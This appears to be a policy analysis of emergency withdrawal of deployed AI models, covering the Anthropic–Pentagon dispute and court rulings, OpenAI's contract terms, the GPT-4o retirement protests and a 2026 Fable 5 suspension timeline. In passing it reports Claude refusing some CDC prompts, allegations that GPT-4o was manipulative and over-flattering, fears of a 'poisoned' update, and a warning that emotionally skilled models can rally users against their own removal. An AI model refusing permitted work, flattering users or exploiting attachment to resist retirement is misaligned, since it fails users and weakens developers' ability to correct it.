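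Claude Gov also has weaker safeguards than the commercial version, which can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't affect the model's behaviour. A developer that wanted to add a filter instead of withdrawing the model would therefore need the Department to install it.

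To change a deployed Claude model, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it, because it cannot update the old one as a software company would update a program. Cloud providers and the Department then test the new model, partly with prompts that imitate real work, before the Department approves it for use. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

In the test case, the developer would first warn the agency, perhaps through the contractor that supplied the model. The agency would then have to decide whether it believed the warning, stop or restrict its use of the model, and find a replacement. If the developer offered a safer model, the agency would want to test it before using it. The developer can choose when to send the warning and can speed up its work on a replacement, but the agency controls the other steps.

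Isolation also affects how dangerous the model is. A model that gives good advice on growing pathogens is less worrying on a closed network with vetted users than on the open internet, so the agency might have a good case for keeping it longer than the bank does. But a model that attacks other computers during ordinary work is more worrying on the closed network, because the other computers on it may hold military secrets.

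Some government agencies use an ordinary hosted service instead of running their own copy of a model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, used the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the service to suit the agency's work. With a hosted service like this, the developer or its cloud partner can switch the model off much as it could for a commercial customer such as a bank.

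### The terms each side wanted

Before the dispute, the Pentagon had few complaints about Anthropic. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for defence customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

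In autumn 2025 the Department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform. It asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

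On 9 January 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that an "any lawful use" provision be included in all the Department of War's contracts for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he told Anthropic that the Department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

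Anthropic and the Department disagreed about how the Department could use Claude while it had access to the model. Anthropic had not asked for a right to withdraw the model suddenly, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. The dispute is therefore only indirect evidence of how the Department would respond to an emergency withdrawal.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, treated Anthropic's two prohibitions as an "operational veto". He said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the Department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. The court understood this as an offer to be flexible. But an officer in the middle of an operation would have good reason to dislike a system that required calling Anthropic, even if Anthropic was willing to help.

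### Six months to stop using a "risk"

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Department and similar agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that the Department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He wrote that Anthropic would continue to provide its services for "no more than six months". The Department made the designation formal on 3 March. Two days later, its chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to apply the ban to contractors.

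The Department kept using Claude after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Trump warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was not helpful during the phase-out. Neither he nor Hegseth named a law requiring Anthropic to keep supplying the model.

Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management said on 27 February that it had blocked Claude, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. Some of these agencies may have used Claude only lightly, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that a customer can often stop using a hosted model within a day, while a military customer with the model in its systems will ask for months to remove it.

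The agency in the test case might act faster than the Department did, because the Department was responding to a dispute over terms and nobody had shown it a test in which Claude did something catastrophic. If the developer could show that the model was attacking nearby computers, the agency would have its own reasons to act quickly. It would probably respond more slowly to a warning about pathogens.

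Withdrawal also affects contractors that have built the model into products they sell to the government. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and that some members would have to re-engineer their products. An agency might therefore stop using its own copy quickly but depend for longer on a contractor's product that uses the same model.

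The Department apparently had not finished removing Claude from its systems nearly seven months after the 180-day instruction. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that a ruling on 25 September allowed the Department "to continue to remove" Claude. A court order had blocked part of the ban since March, which may explain some of the delay.

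### What each side said about an off-switch

The Department's argument about Anthropic's control over Claude changed during the litigation. In his memorandum of 2 March, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during fighting if it thought the Department had crossed one of its "redlines". In a sworn declaration on 17 March, he said Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation.

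Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, answered that the company could not reach the model once it was on the Department's systems. The Department produced no evidence to contradict him. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic could shut Claude off. In later filings, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They still worried that Anthropic might supply a new version it had secretly "poisoned".

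Ramasamy's account is probably right, at least for Claude Gov. Anthropic had an interest in playing down its control, but the Department had an equally strong interest in showing that the control existed, and it eventually conceded the point. Some other developers may have more control, since a company that hosts a government's model on its own servers could still stop the model.

The California court was not persuaded by the worry about updates either, because the Department tests each new model and decides when to install it. This protects the government well against sabotage, but it is an obstacle for a developer trying to fix a dangerous model, because the Department can also reject or delay a safer version. The dangerous version would then keep working as before, since a deployed model doesn't change by itself.

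A developer could try to keep some control by supplying software that stops running unless the developer renews a key every month. This would limit how long a dangerous model could stay in use on an isolated network. But Michael complained in his memorandum of possible "backdoors" that Anthropic did not have, and a key that expired in the middle of an operation would be a real example of what he feared. The agency would probably demand control over the renewals, and the developer could then no longer use the key to withdraw the model.

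### Two courts, two laws

The Department had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. The courts reached opposite results within a month.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
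| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The California court held that § 3252 covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not open insistence on contract terms. It also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The judge noted that the government had acted inconsistently. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security three days before he called it a risk. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

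The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Department. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military procurement during an armed conflict. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the supplier could be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

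Those two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, formed the majority in September. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the majority asked only whether the Department's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. They did not dispute that Anthropic had good intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law, too, required malice.

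The courts also interpreted the same incidents differently. When Claude refused prompts from the CDC, the California judge saw a problem with a commercial product, which Anthropic had fixed promptly. The majority in Washington saw the refusals as evidence that Claude might refuse to cooperate when lives depended on it. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, which the majority saw as a reason for concern. The California judge noted that Anthropic took no action to stop it and that Amodei later told the Department he had no objection.

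On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, summarises its argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely. The prediction is based on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

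For now, the Department can keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the Department. The September ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from buying it.

### Can a safety recall count as a supply-chain risk?

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could make developers more reluctant to ask for a right to withdraw a model from defence systems. The majority wrote that the definition of a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". If motive is irrelevant, a developer that can disable a military model for good safety reasons may look as risky as one that would do so maliciously.

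A developer could reply that a recall right in a signed contract is different from a hidden change to a model. The Department would know about the right, could plan for it and could refuse to buy on those terms. The majority was also worried about Anthropic blocking functions that the Department "deems contractually authorized". If the contract ends authorisation when the developer recalls the model, the recall blocks nothing the contract allows. This is a good argument, but the word "deems" leaves the Department to interpret the contract first. A developer may decide that a clause it will probably never use isn't worth the risk of a costly public label. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures threatened billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue.

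There are good arguments for the government's position. People may die if a tool stops working during an operation, and the developer is badly placed to weigh that risk because it can't see the prompts and may not know that an operation is under way. A company that made the wrong decision would not have to answer to the soldiers or to voters. A remote switch also makes the supplier a target, since an enemy that broke into the company could use it to shut off the tool.

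The developer has knowledge that the government lacks, because its researchers ran the new tests, know how the model behaves elsewhere and may understand why the earlier tests missed the danger. It will also share the blame if the model causes a disaster. If it cannot recall the model, it has to rely on decisions it made before delivery, when it knew less, and on the agency's willingness to listen afterwards. Amodei argues that some uses are beyond what current models can do reliably, which is one reason to settle limits before handing over a copy. Anthropic couldn't enforce such limits technically, but the Department would at least have agreed to them.

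On an isolated network, the agency should probably make the final decision to switch off a model, because only the agency knows what would stop working. This is acceptably safe only if the agency gets the test results quickly and takes them seriously. The dispute gives some reason to doubt that it would take them seriously, because if the Department regards a company as hostile, it may suspect that a warning about a dangerous model is another attempt to gain influence over its operations.

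### OpenAI's terms for federal buyers

As of about December 2024, OpenAI's published terms for federal agencies using its hosted models through GSA's purchasing schedule allowed it to suspend access or end the agreement over a credible risk of harm, regardless of how the agency itself was using the model. Its business customers had accepted essentially the same broad right in 2023 (clause 8.2).

The same clause also limits this freedom. If the agency disputes the suspension, OpenAI must "proceed diligently with performance" until the dispute is resolved, and "comply with any decision of the Contracting Officer". The contracting officer manages the contract for the government, so an employee of the customer makes the first ruling.

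OpenAI's lawyers would argue that a suspension under clause 8.2 is part of performing the agreement, so the duty to continue doesn't require them to restore the model. The agency would point to the words "any decision". If the contracting officer ordered OpenAI to restore the model, the agency would have the better argument, because the clause has no exception for safety. OpenAI could appeal, but the text seems to require it to keep serving the model during the appeal.

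A federal agency could demand a withdrawn model back before the dispute is settled, which customers usually cannot do. A bank that lost a model under OpenAI's business terms, for example, would probably remain without it while the two sides argued. In practice, a contracting officer would be taking a risk by ordering the return of a model that its developer had publicly called dangerous, though an agency with an operation in progress might do it.

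Federal customers were also exempt from material updates to OpenAI's policies unless they agreed to them or the law required them. OpenAI's written policies took precedence over the order form. If the deprecation policy counted as one of these policies, an agency could have relied on the notice period in force when it signed, but it would also have had to accept any safety exception in that version.

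The version GSA approved in April 2026 uses the narrower "Security Emergency" wording from OpenAI's current business terms, so an agency with harmless uses could now object to a suspension on the same grounds as the bank. In 2026, GSA also proposed a separate clause for AI purchases, which could change these terms again if it becomes final.

As the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. In an internal memorandum that The Information published, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater". His description calls for some caution, because he was criticising a rival at a very bad time for his own company. The layer's value in an emergency would depend on who operates it. If OpenAI does, it might be able to block dangerous requests without withdrawing the model, but if the Pentagon does, OpenAI would be in much the same position as Anthropic.

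Hegseth's order of 9 January covers every AI supplier, so any contract that Google or xAI has signed with the Department since then should also allow any lawful use. That wording determines what the Department may do with a model but doesn't set how long the supplier must provide it, so a developer could accept it and still negotiate a right to withdraw. The Department might argue that a withdrawal denies it every lawful use at once, but that reading would treat permission to use a model as an obligation to keep supplying it.

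### Powers to compel supply

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, lets the president require companies to accept government orders that promote the national defence and to fill them before other customers' orders. Most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

Hegseth wanted to use the Act to get Claude without its restrictions. Anthropic could have objected that it didn't sell such a product, and that the government was ordering it to make a new one or accept new terms. The government would have a simpler case if a developer withdrew a model in an emergency, because it would only be asking the developer to keep supplying a model it already sold.

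The developer's best defence might be to withdraw the model from everyone, so that it could say it no longer supplied it. Under the Commerce Department's rules for these orders, a company may reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or one from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. That defence would fail if the developer cut off only the Pentagon and kept serving the bank. Even after a full withdrawal, the government could argue that a company shouldn't escape an order by discontinuing a product the week before, particularly if the weights were still in storage.

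The Act also generally shields companies from damages for acts that result from complying with an order, so a developer forced to keep a dangerous model running would have a partial defence against a later lawsuit. This protection would not repair the developer's reputation or help anyone the model had injured.

The government may not need the Act for a model on an isolated network, because it already has a working copy. If the developer ended the licence and the agency kept using the model, the developer would struggle to get a court to stop the agency. Federal law generally limits a copyright owner to claiming money when the government infringes, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. The government would need to compel the developer only to do things it couldn't do itself, such as run a hosted service or train the next version.

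## User dependence and the retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025, people who used ChatGPT at home persuaded OpenAI to promise to bring back GPT-4o about a day after the company removed it. They had no copy of the model, no reserved capacity and little contractual protection, whereas a defence agency can keep using a withdrawn model because it has its own copy.

That model was GPT-4o, which many of the protesters described as a friend. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026 and this time did not restore it. OpenAI presented neither removal as a response to danger, so they are only indirect evidence of what attached users could do to stop an emergency withdrawal.

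### The removal and return in August 2025

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT, though API customers kept GPT-4o. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) pointed out that individual users got no notice period. They lost the old models as soon as GPT-5 reached their accounts, and when they reopened old conversations, a GPT-5 model answered.

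Most of the anger was about GPT-5's manner. Fortune (2025) reported that users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o and compared it to an "overworked secretary". Some said on Reddit that they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*.

On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that the company would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to Plus, its standard paid plan, and would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. Storyboard18's *'We hear you'* (2025) reported on 11 August that customers on the Pro, Team and Enterprise plans could also switch it back on, but free users could not. The next day, Altman wrote that GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paid users and added, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice."

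After restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI confirmed in September that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. This withdrew GPT-4o from some of the conversations where it might do the most harm and left it available for the rest. Many users objected to this too. Of the protest posts in Wu's study that made a demand, 21% opposed such interventions in the model's behavior.

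### Fifteen days' notice

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" without saying how many days that meant, but users could fairly have expected more than 15. OpenAI now promises API customers about twelve times as much notice before it retires a generally available model.

OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o when it did because it had built some of what people liked about the model into newer ones, and because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates demand. It may be a share of all ChatGPT users, including free users, who had been unable to choose GPT-4o since August 2025. If, for example, one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had a choice. Even 0.1% of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week that August would be 700,000 people.

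Three days before the deadline, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were protesting again, but OpenAI kept to its date. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could still use GPT-4o in their customised GPTs until 3 April. This gave them 64 days' notice, while private users, including those who treated the model as a companion, got 15.

OpenAI had named GPT-5.1 as one of the two models it had improved in response to feedback about GPT-4o. It retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o, so anyone who had settled on GPT-5.1 as a replacement had to switch again.

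Moving to the API only partly preserved users' access to GPT-4o. Until 17 February, developers could request the version ChatGPT had used, under the general name "chatgpt-4o-latest". OpenAI then removed that name and, according to Wu, never released a dated snapshot of the later version. The newest snapshot left in the API dates from November 2024, so a private chatbot built on it would differ somewhat from the GPT-4o that users remembered. OpenAI plans to shut down that snapshot too, in January 2027.

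### What the protesters said they had lost

Two studies examined posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covered the first nine days, and Wu's study covered eight months.

| | Lai | Wu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | 6–14 August 2025 | August 2025 to March 2026 |
| Posts | 1,482, in English | 61,846, in 38 languages |
| Accounts | 381 | 6,270 |
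| Who classified the posts | Two researchers | GPT-4o mini, using Wu's categories |
| Attachment to the model | 27% of all posts | 37% of posts that gave a reason |
| Reliance on it as a tool or collaborator | 13% of all posts | 11% of posts that gave a reason |

The two studies' percentages have different bases, so they aren't directly comparable. But within each study, attachment was at least twice as common as practical reliance. Lai found both in 6.3% of posts. In the larger study, 31% of the posts that gave a reason praised GPT-4o's style or the quality of its answers, and 28% complained that nothing else was equivalent.

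Lai's 13% probably overstates how many people had lost a working tool. It seems to include posts about feeling more confident or better understood, which could as easily count as attachment. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, fit the category for productivity and automation. Some of those users did describe serious disruption, including one who called the sudden loss of GPT-4o a huge blow to a creative business.

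Both samples come from people who had joined a protest, so they can't show how common attachment was among ChatGPT's users. In Lai's sample, the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts. Wu's classifications need extra caution because the reliability checks are unfinished. One person has recoded the reasons given in 200 posts, with moderate to good agreement, but nobody has yet checked the coding of the demands.

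Lai also looked at why private grief turned into a campaign. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to discuss users' rights (28% versus 15%), but not clearly more likely to discuss grief. Of the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% discussed rights. The numbers are small and don't prove that the loss of choice caused the campaign. But an emergency withdrawal necessarily removes the choice, so a developer should expect users to complain about their rights even if it handles the withdrawal kindly.

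### People who lost other AI companions

Research on dedicated companion apps suggests that the distress behind such posts is often real. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examines Replika, an app that lets users create an artificial friend or partner. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could reach sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere.

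Replika users described heartbreak and rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that posts about mental health in Replika's Reddit community rose fivefold, but only from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* found that negative posts of all kinds stayed more common than before for close to a month.

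A later study by De Freitas and others compared the Replika change with the launch of GPT-5, using 54,861 posts and seven surveys of 1,452 people in total. As *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarises it, after both events people wrote more negatively, spoke more of loss and more often wanted the old version back. GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, but some of its users evidently reacted as users of a companion app would.

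*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. It covers 30 cases in which a company removed or changed an AI companion, and analyses 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments around 19 of them. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after such changes, and language about grief became more emotionally intense. The study used posts from three unrelated communities to account for wider trends. Its software classifies wording, so the results don't show how many people were in danger, and an angry joke about dying might count as suicidal expression.

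Half of the 30 cases had a safety or regulatory reason, though Do and colleagues define this broadly enough to include copyright claims and app-store rules. In 20 cases the company gave no adequate warning, and in 22 it offered no practical help with the transition. Sudden changes for non-commercial reasons are therefore already fairly common for companion apps, and companies usually handle them badly.

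### What consumer terms allowed

OpenAI's contract with its users did not make it restore GPT-4o. The December 2024 terms of use for individuals, which applied to the first removal, let OpenAI discontinue its services if it gave advance notice and refunded prepaid, unused services. A subscriber could have argued that removing eight models overnight broke these terms. OpenAI could have answered that the service was ChatGPT, which still worked. This menu argument is stronger against a subscriber than against the bank because no order form named GPT-4o.

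A subscriber who won would have recovered little, because the terms capped OpenAI's liability at what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, or $100 if that was more. For a Plus subscriber paying $20 a month, the cap was $240. European subscribers may have had a stronger complaint under the EU's Digital Content Directive, because OpenAI gave no advance notice in August.

Anthropic's consumer terms, as they stood in 2025, gave the company even more freedom. It could change, suspend or discontinue any part of its services without notice. It said it would try to give reasonable notice before it stopped offering a service, except in urgent situations such as security problems. Anthropic's commercial terms have no comparable wording. If Anthropic were the developer in the test case, it would have a clearer right to withdraw the model from somebody using Claude at home than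 from the bank. (Both companies revise their consumer terms often, so subscribers should check the current text.)

Public pressure and the threat of lost subscriptions explain the August reversal much better. Altman said he was responding to users' feedback, and OpenAI restored the model only for paying users. Few protesters seem to have thought in terms of legal claims either. Of the 27,560 posts in which Wu found a demand, 46% contained a demand for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% for access to GPT-4o, and only 1% for compensation or a similar remedy.

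Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people cancelled. If 100,000 Plus subscribers had left, OpenAI would have lost $24 million a year, a loss it could easily have survived. The embarrassment may have mattered more, because the complaints were spoiling the launch of its most important product. Altman admitted to reporters that "we totally screwed up some things on the rollout".

### When attachment is the danger

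Critics of GPT-4o saw users' attachment to the model as a reason to retire it. OpenAI had rolled back an over-flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Shortly before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency" (quoted by Willison). It later presented lower emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements.

Lawsuits made the criticism much more serious. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, deepened his dependence on it and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. In November, seven more lawsuits accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and too eager to please. Four of the seven concerned users who had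 died by suicide.

These are allegations, and OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits when it announced the final retirement. But the lawsuits still gave OpenAI a reason to want to retire the model. If it had stayed in service longer, another user could have been harmed, and that user's lawyers would have asked why OpenAI had brought the model back.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model that is very good at emotional conversation can lead its users to campaign against its removal. This can happen even if the model has no plan to preserve itself. A developer that rewards warmth in training because users like it may end up with a product that is hard to withdraw.

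But attachment isn't always harmful. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, notes that the available evidence does not establish that emotional dependency on AI companions is a clinical disorder. Some of Lai's protesters credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety or depression. They may have been wrong about what helped them, but a developer can't assume that everyone who misses a model is better off without it.

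Removing the model is risky for vulnerable users too. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* describes distress after a sudden loss as an expected response, and warns of more extreme risks in rare cases, such as users with delusional attachments. Sudden withdrawal may therefore do the most harm to the people who would gain most from ending a harmful relationship with a chatbot. If dependence is the only danger, a developer usually has good reason to reduce access gradually, with filters and warnings, but that argument fails if the model could also help somebody build a weapon.

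### Could users stop a safety withdrawal?

The August protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months, although OpenAI wanted to retire it and had already admitted that the model handled vulnerable users imperfectly. Replika is an even better example of users' power, because the company had made its change under pressure from a regulator. On 24 March 2023, within two months of the Italian order, it let people who had joined before February restore the old behaviour.

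*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English reactions to the switch, suggests that governments have limited time to regulate a model's behaviour before too many people become attached to it and resist any change. On this view, a developer that takes eight months to discover a danger, as in the test case, may discover it too late.

However, OpenAI's reversal of a product decision within a day is weak evidence about how a withdrawal for safety would go. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August largely to replace a confusing menu with a single system that chose the model automatically. Restoring it took some computing capacity and was somewhat embarrassing, but OpenAI had no safety warning to retract because it had not said the model was too dangerous to sell. A developer that had announced a serious danger would find it much harder to give in, because it would have to explain to regulators,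 and perhaps later to a court, why the danger no longer mattered.

The February retirement also suggests that users don't have a veto. Wu found more #keep4o posts around the final retirement than at any other time in the eight months, but OpenAI still went ahead. By then it had given some notice, offered warmer replacements and seen usage fall. The protesters were probably most powerful in August because OpenAI had surprised them and had no strong reason to refuse their demands.

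The resistance a developer meets should therefore depend on who is in danger. If the model in the test case gives good advice on growing pathogens, the potential victims are mostly strangers to its users. Some users would still object, but they would have to argue that their conversations were worth the risk to everybody else. If the danger is dependence, the people at risk are the ones asking to keep the model, and many of them deny that it harms them. The developer then faces stronger opposition, and its evidence of harm is more disputed.

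It also matters whether users believe the explanation for withdrawing a model. During the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon, in a since-deleted post. A user who had seen both might reasonably suspect that a later safety warning was an excuse to remove an unfashionable product. A developer with evidence of danger should publish as much of it as it safely can on the first day, and shouldn't mix it with claims that the new model is better.

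### Helping users after a sudden loss

Anthropic gives advice to people who lose a model they value. In Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, the company acknowledges that retirement has costs, particularly for those who value a model's character "on a personal level". It suggests that users:

- try newer models as soon as it announces a deprecation, and compare them with the old one on the conversations that matter most;
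- turn on memory and let Claude search past chats, so that a new model can pick up their preferences;
- ask Claude to review conversations they enjoyed and write instructions for itself based on them;
- remember that Anthropic has deprecated most of its models about a year after release.

This is guidance, so it gives users no right to any of these things. An emergency withdrawal would rule out the side-by-side comparison, but the second and third suggestions would still work afterwards if users kept their old conversations. A developer should therefore keep chat histories readable, or let users export them, even when it switches off the model.

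The companion research supports giving this kind of help. Do and colleagues found that users' immediate reactions were worse on several measures when companies provided no practical support. They also cite an experiment in which a warning before the end of an interaction reduced feelings of loss, especially among more attached users. Even an hour's warning might let some people say goodbye, though a developer facing an urgent danger may not be able to wait that long.

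Attached users would probably notice if a developer tried to avoid the problem by quietly replacing the model and keeping its name. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found complaints about a drifting personality in 22% of discussions about models, even when the version had supposedly stayed the same. Some of those changes may have been imaginary, but a developer could not assume that these users would miss a real one.

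Uncertainty about whether a model will return can also prolong the distress. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that users who thought a change was reversible became trapped in attempts to fix it. A developer that has suspended a model and doesn't know whether it can make it safe can't remove this uncertainty, but it can say when it will give its next update and avoid promising a return just to calm the protest.

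## How fast models have been withdrawn in practice

Users lost access to Claude Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June 2026 and did not get it back for more than 18 days. Anthropic and AWS both announced its removal within about four hours of a government order, without the advance notice promised in deprecation policies.

The Fable 5 case shows that a developer can withdraw a model from several platforms in an evening. It is weaker evidence that the model in the test case could be withdrawn as quickly, because Fable 5 had been on sale only three days and Anthropic was obeying an order. No developer appears to have voluntarily withdrawn a long-established model everywhere because it had come to think the model was dangerous.

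### The evening of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry and GitHub all offered Fable 5 from the first day.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) reports that a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing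 earlier about a national security threat.

Anthropic switched off both models for everybody. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

| Eastern time | Event | Time since the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the order | None |
| 12 June, 6:51 pm | The 90 minutes run out, if they began on receipt | 1 h 30 min |
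| 12 June, 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | 3 h 29 min |
| 12 June, 9:26 pm | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 4 h 5 min |
| 13 June, 4:25 am | Netlify, a web-hosting company, reports that requests to Fable 5 are failing | 11 h 4 min |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | 14 days |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 | 18 days |
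| 1 July, 2:50 am | A customer's test of Fable 5 on Bedrock succeeds | 18 days 9 h |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 on its own services | About 18 to 19 days |

The evening's times come from companies' status notices. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's notice, is stamped 12:50 am on 13 June, with no time zone. IsDown almost certainly uses UTC, because its stamp on the AWS notice matches the UTC stamp in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). That would put Anthropic's notice at 8:50 pm Eastern on 12 June.

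Anthropic may have switched off the model on its own service before its public notice at 6:51 pm. If the two happened at the same time, Anthropic took about two hours longer than Fortune's source says the government allowed.

### What the clouds did

AWS told customers that "Anthropic has asked us to revoke access" to both models "for all users in all regions", according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). AWS's notice appeared 36 minutes after Anthropic's. Because AWS runs the models on Bedrock, this is the best public evidence that a cloud company can carry out a developer's request the same evening on a platform the cloud company operates.

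AWS's reasons for complying are less clear. The Commerce Department addressed its letter to Anthropic's chief executive, so it may not have directly bound AWS, which may simply have done what Anthropic asked. But AWS knew about the order, and its lawyers would have worried about continuing to serve foreigners a model that the government had just restricted. Amazon's researchers had also found the problem that led to the order. A cloud company is unlikely to have stronger reasons to cooperate than AWS had that night.

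Microsoft's part was smaller because Anthropic runs Claude on Foundry and could stop it there without Microsoft. Microsoft's weaker promises for previews probably still applied to Foundry's customers on 12 June, because Microsoft did not make Claude generally available there until 29 June, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026).

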